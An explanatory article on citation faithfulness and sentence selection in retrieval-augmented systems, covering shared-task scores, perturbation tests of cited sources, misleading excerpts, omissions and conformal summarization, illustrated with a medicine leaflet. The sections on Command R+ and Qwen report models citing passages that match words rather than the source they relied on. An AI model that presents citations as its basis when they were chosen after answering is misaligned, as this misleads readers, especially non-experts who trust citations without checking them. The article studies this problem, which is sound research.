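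The best strict F1 in 2025 was 60.5% with the preliminary labels. After the annotators settled their disagreements, a different team had the best score, 58.8%, and the earlier leader dropped to 50.1%. With the final labels, the organisers' baseline, Llama 3.3 70B with a simple prompt to answer and cite, had a precision of 65.3% but a recall of only 32.8%. It cited too little evidence, much as other models chose too few options in multiple-choice tests. Of the 24 teams that described their systems, 20 selected the evidence before writing the answer.

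In 2026, the organisers made selecting the evidence a separate task, and the winning F1 for essential sentences rose to 63.7%. They also added a task in which systems received an answer written by a clinician and had to link each of its sentences to the notes. Scores on this task were much higher in the results that Majeedi and colleagues reproduce, where the best system had an F1 of 81.5%, with 88.0% precision and 75.9% recall.

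The two tasks used different numbers of cases (47 for selection and 147 for linking) and scored different things, so the 18-point gap is only a rough guide. But it makes sense that linking would be easier, because a finished answer already contains the claims that need support. Majeedi and colleagues had the model check each link, partly by asking whether the answer would lose specific evidence without that sentence. In Arvan and colleagues' system, five runs voted on each link. Requiring three votes instead of four raised recall by 4.2 points on the practice cases and lowered precision by 2.4.

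These results are useful for adding sources to a finished text, as VeriTrail does when it checks claims. They also mean that a model can often find a respectable source for an answer it reached some other way.

### Testing whether the model relied on its source

Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The model answered a question using five retrieved documents. The researchers took a phrase for which it had cited a document, typically two to four tokens long, added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, the citation was probably based on matching words instead of where the answer came from.

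When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the researchers had picked that document at random, 57% if it was relevant but not cited before, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful, so the paper's abstract goes too far in describing up to 57% of citations as post-rationalized.

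Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 with a control. They measured

effect = P(cited | phrase added) − P(cited | phrase not added),

so that a passage the model would have cited anyway doesn't count as evidence.

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited 79–90% of these passages with the added phrase and 100% without it. The control rate was 100% because they had chosen the passages for being cited. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was zero, because removing the phrase restores the original prompt and the model then gives its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that claim.

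In one of their cases, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

The table shows the percentage of tested claims for which this happened with relevant passages that the model had not cited. The last three models are search agents that other researchers trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct final answers.

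| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training for correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. The test was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it rules out a big improvement but not a small one.

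The rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, but the two tests used different models, phrases and scoring. For example, Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, while Wallat and colleagues left out claims whose phrase didn't reappear.

I would be careful with the word "unfaithful" here.

The experiment shows that a few matching words can move a citation to a passage that doesn't support the claim, but not that the answer came from memory. Qwen may well have read Ledger's name in the right passage and then chosen its citation poorly. The added words, "Heath Ledger plays the", also hint at the answer when they end a text about the Joker. An unchanged citation doesn't prove that the model relied on the passage either, because a model that searches for support after answering would usually pick the best match too.

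*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't show how a model produces citations. It uses activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from another run to see what changes. Feng and Steinhardt did something similar when they swapped the markers for France and Thailand. Patching identifies the components that influence citations, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial services don't have.

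Developers can still run a simpler test by changing the source. If they change the leaflet's limit to 8 mg and the model still answers "10 mg [2]", the figure can't have come from sentence 2. Wallat and colleagues propose a similar condition, but note that a model might legitimately use other evidence when one document changes. The test therefore works best when only one sentence contains the fact.

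The model can also select its evidence before it answers. One call returns the indices, the program looks up the sentences, and a second call writes the answer from those sentences alone. The answer then can't draw on the rest of the document, although it can still draw on the model's training. *REFACT* (2026) trains models to follow a similar order by restating facts from the source while they reason, with a reward that favours restated facts sufficient for the answer. It reports more faithful behaviour when the source is altered.

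### Does reliance matter to the reader?

One reply is that a supporting source is useful however the model found it. A patient who reads "You can take up to 10 mg a day" and then sees the same limit in sentence 2 has support for the dose, whether the model took the number from that sentence or from its training data. Willison values quotations because the user can confirm that the text came from the document, and Wallat and colleagues agree that citations make claims easier to verify.

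This is convincing when the reader checks the source and can understand it. Wallat and colleagues point out that legal and medical documents are often too complex for a quick comparison, so people trust the system instead. *How Do LLMs Cite?* adds that citations matter most to people who depend on AI for information but lack the expertise to assess the documents. For them, a citation serves more as a sign that the system has consulted sources than as something to check.

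Reliance matters more to the system's operator. A model that answers from memory and then looks for support will do well, with citations that look good, when tested on documents that agree with common knowledge. It can fail when a document differs from what the model learned. If a new edition of the leaflet lowers the limit to 5 mg, the model may still answer "10 mg" and cite the sentence with the new limit, because that is still the sentence about the maximum dose.

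## When an exact excerpt misleads or leaves something out

An exact excerpt can mislead even with no generated answer beside it. In the leaflet, sentence 2 without sentence 3 omits the exception for patients under specialist care, and sentence 5 alone does not show what "it" refers to.

Two true sentences can also mislead when they appear together. If the model returns sentences 1 and 3, the patient reads "Adults take one 5 mg tablet each morning. This limit does not apply to patients under specialist care." Without sentence 2, "this limit" seems to mean one tablet a day. This can happen even without a word like "this". Suppose a longer leaflet describes a clinical trial, where sentence 12 is "Dizziness was the most common side effect", sentence 29 explains that one of the hospitals had closed, and sentence 30 is "Forty patients left the trial early". If the excerpt includes only 12 and 30,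 the patients seem to have left because of dizziness.

### Errors in extracted news summaries

The main study of these errors, *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022), tested 16 systems that predate current language models and extract text instead of writing it. Each system summarized 100 news articles. Two annotators compared the 1,600 summaries with the articles and found at least one problem in 30.3% of them.

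| Error type | What goes wrong | Share of summaries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "this" now refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% | Sentences 1 and 3 of the leaflet |
| Incomplete coreference | A word such as "it" has no clear referent | 15.4% | Sentence 5 alone |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or sentence fragment connects to the wrong text | 1.1% | "More than 200 climbers have died" + "to clean up the trash" |
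| Incomplete discourse | A linking word such as "but" has lost the text it links to | 10.7% | "But they do leave their trash" as an opening |
| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9% | Sentence 2 without sentence 3 |

The climbing examples come from an article about an Indian army expedition to collect rubbish on Mount Everest. The 200 climbers had died trying to reach the summit. The system whose output said they died cleaning up had joined parts of sentences, which can't happen when a system selects whole sentences by number. But another system made a similar error with whole sentences. It put "That's why an experienced climbing group…" straight after a sentence about how few climbers reach the top, so the failed climbs seemed to be the reason for the expedition.

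Most of the problems behind the 30.3% were incomplete references and links, which are more likely to confuse a reader than to misinform one. The two types that make a summary unsupported by its article together affected at most 5% of summaries. However, the 4.9% counted as misleading is a strict figure, because it includes only the 79 summaries that both annotators found misleading, out of 149 that at least one did.

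Taking the first three sentences of each article caused the fewest problems, because an article's opening is usually coherent. The two systems that caused the most problems had picked text for its word overlap with a human-written summary. A set of sentences can also score well on precision and recall if each one is relevant, even when they make little sense together.

### Newer tests with language models

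In *Relevant but Incomplete*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in programs that shorten a text before a language model reads it. In one example, the shortened text kept a mention of Tim DuBois and the fact that Southwest City is in McDonald County, but it omitted the sentence giving Southwest City as DuBois's birthplace, so the model couldn't connect him with the county.

The researchers tested six such programs on 184 questions that each required two linked facts. When the programs kept 30% of the text, 32% to 60% of cases had this kind of gap. With one program, Beaver, the rate rose from 6.3% when it kept 70% of the text to 53.5% when it kept 20%. Even GPT-5.5, a stronger reader, was 8.8 percentage points less accurate on one dataset with Beaver's shortened texts than with texts that kept both supporting paragraphs.

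The gaps arise because these programs typically score each piece of text separately and keep the highest-scoring pieces. Suppose there is room for two sentences of the leaflet, and sentences 1, 2 and 3 score 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 for the question about the maximum dose. The program keeps 1 and 2 because it adds no bonus for keeping a rule and its exception, sentences 2 and 3, together. A language model that lists sentence numbers can consider the sentences together, so it may do better, but Hu and colleagues didn't test this. Their questions were also designed to depend on linked facts, so ordinary questions should produce fewer gaps.

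Checking each sentence separately can't reveal a false link between sentences. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had GPT-4o mini retell accurate summaries of books and television episodes with the events in a different order, so that causes and effects appeared to change. They tested whether automatic evaluators gave the accurate versions higher scores. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, FactScore, which checks facts one by one, scored 50.5. The best evaluator, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text, scored 64.2. Newer models may well do better. Displaying selected units in document order prevents this kind of reordering, but not the false links that appear when the sentences in between are missing.

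A true passage can also be about the wrong case. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions that they had already answered correctly without help, such as a state's minimum wage on a given date. Each question came with a true passage about a different year, place or namesake. The models switched to the passage's answer in 29.3% of cases, even though the passage stated which year, place or person it described. When they also had the right passage, the rate fell to 0.9%. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and couldn't reason before answering, so the 29.3% rate may not hold for stronger models. The result matters most for systems in which one model selects sentences and another answers from them.

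### Restoring the context

The simplest remedy is to display each selected sentence with its neighbours. If the model returns only sentence 2, the patient also sees 1 and 3, which restores the exception and adds one irrelevant sentence. If the model returns only sentence 5, the patient also sees 4, which explains "it", and 6, which adds unwanted storage advice. Adding one neighbour on each side can triple the length of an excerpt, and it helps only if the missing text is close by. In a set of long documents that Hu and colleagues shortened, sentences that had lost the first mention of a person or thing were on average 89 sentences away from it, though a nearer sentence may sometimes have given the same information. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) notes a similar difficulty in law, where an exception in a privacy policy may depend on definitions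 from much earlier in the document.

A program can instead store which sentences belong together. For the leaflet, it would record that sentences 2 and 3 require each other and that 5 requires 4. After the lookup, it would add any required sentences that were missing. Putting 2 and 3 in one unit has the same effect, but with the usual drawbacks of larger units. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 summarizer by Durrett, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein that couldn't extract a sentence without the text its pronouns depended on.

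That rule would catch sentence 5 without 4, because the word "it" shows that something is missing, but it wouldn't catch 2 without 3, because nothing in "Do not exceed 10 mg in a day" indicates that an exception follows. Someone has to find the exceptions elsewhere in the document and link them to the rules they restrict. A pharmacist could do this by hand for one leaflet, but a large collection would need a model, which will miss some links. The model's mistakes can't introduce invented text, though, because the program only adds sentences from the source.

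Two results suggest that such links are useful. Hu and colleagues trained a small model to find deleted sentences that the remaining text needed. Restoring them raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's answers on one dataset by 4.7 points, while the share of text kept rose only from 30% to 31%. Using hand-made labels to restore the right paragraph raised accuracy by 29 to 34 points on the questions with gaps, so there is room for improvement. *CA-RAG* (2026) reports that searches based on relevance alone repeatedly missed obligations such as safeguards for sending data abroad, and that using the document's structure recovered many more of them.

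Highlighting the selected sentences in the full document lets the reader see what surrounds them. This works well for the leaflet, where the exception is on the next line. In a 50-page contract, the reader has more to read, and the exception may be many pages away. If there is no room to show the full document, the program can at least put a mark such as "[…]" between sentences that weren't consecutive, so that readers don't mistake sentences 12 and 30 for a single passage.

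### Rewriting a sentence to stand alone

Another remedy, which researchers call decontextualisation, is to rewrite the sentence so that it makes sense by itself. Sentence 5 would become "If dizziness lasts more than two days, call the clinic." The result is short and clear, but the model wrote it, so the lookup no longer guarantees the wording.

*Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (Deng, Chen and Vlachos, 2025) divides the task into steps. The model splits the sentence and its context into short units of meaning, marks the unclear ones, selects the units that explain them and then rewrites the sentence. With GPT-4o, 87.5% of the parts marked as unclear did need rewriting, and about 84% of the explanatory units selected were right. These are precision figures, so they don't show how many unclear parts the model missed. The rewritten sentences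 were closer to human rewrites than those from a plain prompt, but slightly less close than those from a T5 model trained on 11,000 examples.

The paper's example shows how easily a rewrite can add outside information. The source text mentions "the copper statue", which the rewrite correctly identifies as the Statue of Liberty. The rewrite also expands the builder's name from Gustave Eiffel to Alexandre Gustave Eiffel, which is correct but isn't in the source. A model could just as easily add the usual dose of a medicine when the leaflet gives a different one.

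Changing only the unclear word is safer, but a program can still get it wrong. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that found incorrect references in the news summaries and replaced them with the name or phrase from the article. It found fewer than half of the errors the annotators had marked. Of the 28 real errors it tried to correct, it fixed 16.

A more cautious version would leave the sentence unchanged and add the explanation in brackets, as editors do: "If it [dizziness] lasts more than two days, call the clinic." The program can require the bracketed words to appear in the source. The model might still choose the wrong words, but the reader can see which words it added.

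### Omission leaves nothing to check

Checking the indices cannot show that the model should have returned "2, 3" instead of "2". Finding the omission requires rereading the document and judging what the model left out.

Even systems designed to rule out invented text often omit information, as the clinicians found with SafeLLM's Safety strategy. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation for Health Documents* (2025) describes a system that always drew its answers from the source documents but could miss information that changed an answer's meaning.

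*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, called "hallucination-free" in the paper's subtitle, that answers questions about language-processing research with exact extracts only. Its best model had a precision of 65.4% and a recall of 45.4%, counted in words, so it missed more than half of the relevant text. Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged longer selections, had the highest recall, 73.0%, but a precision of only 34.2%. The test had just 20 questions and 100 passages, which the researchers annotated themselves, and they acknowledge that judging relevance was difficult. The scores are too uncertain to rank the models closely, but they clearly show that an exact extract can be badly incomplete.

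*OmitEHR* (2026), a system that looks for omissions in generated summaries of hospital records, counts a source sentence as an omission if it belongs in the summary and the summary doesn't cover its content. With index selection, coverage is usually easy to check because the program has a record of which sentences it displayed. Judging whether a sentence belongs is harder. OmitEHR learns this from summaries that clinicians wrote, and lets its user set how many possible omissions to review. Reviewing more of them finds more omissions but takes more time.

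### Setting a limit on omissions

Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, developed a way to control how often a summary leaves out too much. Their method, Conformal Importance Summarization, keeps every sentence whose importance score reaches a threshold, which is set using documents in which the important sentences are already known. The user chooses the share of important sentences a summary must keep (β) and the share of documents in which it may fail to do so (α).

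1. A language model or another program gives every sentence *c* a score R(c), for example between 0 and 1.
2. For each of *n* labelled documents, the program finds S, the highest threshold that would keep at least a share β of the important sentences.
3. It sorts the *n* values of S from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is the final threshold, q.
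4. In a new document, it keeps every sentence with R(c) ≥ q.

Suppose the leaflet is one of the labelled documents, sentences 2 and 3 are the important ones, and the six sentences score 0.6, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. To keep both important sentences (β = 1), the threshold can't be higher than 0.4, so S = 0.4. Because sentence 3 scores so low, the summary also includes three irrelevant sentences (1, 4 and 5) and leaves out only the last.

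The guarantee is

P(share of important sentences kept ≥ β) ≥ 1 − α.

A summary keeps enough of the important sentences exactly when its document's S is at least q. If the new document is like the labelled ones, its S is equally likely to fall in any position among theirs. With 100 labelled documents and α = 0.2, q is the 20th-lowest value, and the chance that the new document's S falls below it is 20/101, or just under 20%. This argument doesn't require accurate scores, but bad scores make the summary longer because the threshold has to be lower to keep the important sentences.

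The guarantee requires the new document and the labelled ones to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would be equally likely. It doesn't extend from a threshold set on leaflets for adults to vaccine leaflets or contracts. The labels must also reflect what the reader considers important. Kuwahara and colleagues give the example of a doctor and an administrator, who would mark different sentences in the same clinical notes and so need different thresholds.

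In tests on earnings calls, the method met its targets on average over 400 random splits of the data, as the theory predicts. The table shows how much it could shorten different kinds of text with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, α = 0.2 and β = 0.8.

| Text | Average sentences | Important sentences | Sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 46 | 10% | 37% |
| Customer-service conversations | 26 | 27% | 49% |
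| News articles | 31 | 10% | 26% |
| Full scientific papers | 216 | 1.4% | 47% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 6 | 81% | 14% |

The method produces long summaries. An average earnings call has about five important sentences, and the method keeps about 29 to avoid losing them. For a scientific paper, it keeps about 114 sentences to avoid losing three. When GPT-4o mini selected the important sentences directly, its summaries were shorter for the same recall, but the user couldn't choose the level of recall.

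The settings in the table are also too lenient for medicine. They allow one summary in five to miss its target, without showing which one. A summary that meets the target may still omit one important sentence in five, and because all important sentences count equally, the omitted one could be the exception to a dose limit. Stricter settings keep more text and require more labelled documents. With n labelled documents, the smallest possible failure rate α is 1/(n + 1), so a rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 documents.

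Kuwahara and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the extracted sentences to make them shorter and smoother. The rewritten versions have no guarantee. On the earnings calls, they met the target less often than the extracts, but much more often than summaries the model wrote directly from the full text, which met it in 55–70% of cases. *CARE* (2026) points out that medical summaries are usually rewritten and that the 2025 method doesn't cover hallucinations or the work of reviewing a summary. *CARE* extends this kind of control to omissions and hallucinations in generated summaries.

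The same method should work for selecting sentences that answer a question, if the labelled set pairs questions with documents. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) aims to bring many such selection tasks under one framework. The model would have to score every sentence instead of listing a few indices, so its output would be longer.

### Tasks that need more than selection

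The document doesn't state the answers to some questions, such as how many tablets a patient can take in a day. Index selection can display sentences 1 and 2, but the patient must then divide 10 mg by 5 mg. A program could do the arithmetic, but a model would still have to choose the numbers and the operation.

A calculation based on an excerpt can also be wrong because of what the excerpt leaves out. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) tested models on numerical questions about credit card agreements. The models answered 75.5% of questions correctly with the full agreement and 72.9% with eight retrieved excerpts. Accuracy fell mainly because the excerpts lacked some of the contract's details. The drop is small, but a customer given a wrong total can't tell from it that a fee or condition was missing.

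Looking up a sentence in the original can't provide a translation. But if the manufacturer publishes the leaflet in several languages, a program could match the sentences in advance. The model would select sentence 2 in English, and the patient would read sentence 2 of the official Polish version. Without an official translation, the program can display the model's translation beside the original, but only readers who know both languages can compare them.

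Tables and images are difficult because the units are text. When Recski and colleagues converted research papers for ACL-Verbatim, placeholders replaced the figures and some formulas. If a figure or table contained the answer, the annotators marked its caption. A caption can lead readers to the right chart, but they still have to find the value there. A program could store each image as a unit and display it whole, but selecting the right one would require either a description of each image or a model that can read images.

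Selecting text can reveal a contradiction but can't resolve it. If a leaflet gives the maximum dose as 10 mg on one page and 8 mg on another, an excerpt with only one figure hides the conflict. Models are poor judges of which figure to trust. Wang and colleagues gave six models a correct passage together with one that contradicted it. The models chose the false answer in 38.1% of cases when the false passage came first and in 3.9% when it came second, although they had answered all these questions correctly without any passage. For a dose limit, it is safer to display both sentences with a fixed warning that they conflict and leave the decision to a pharmacist.
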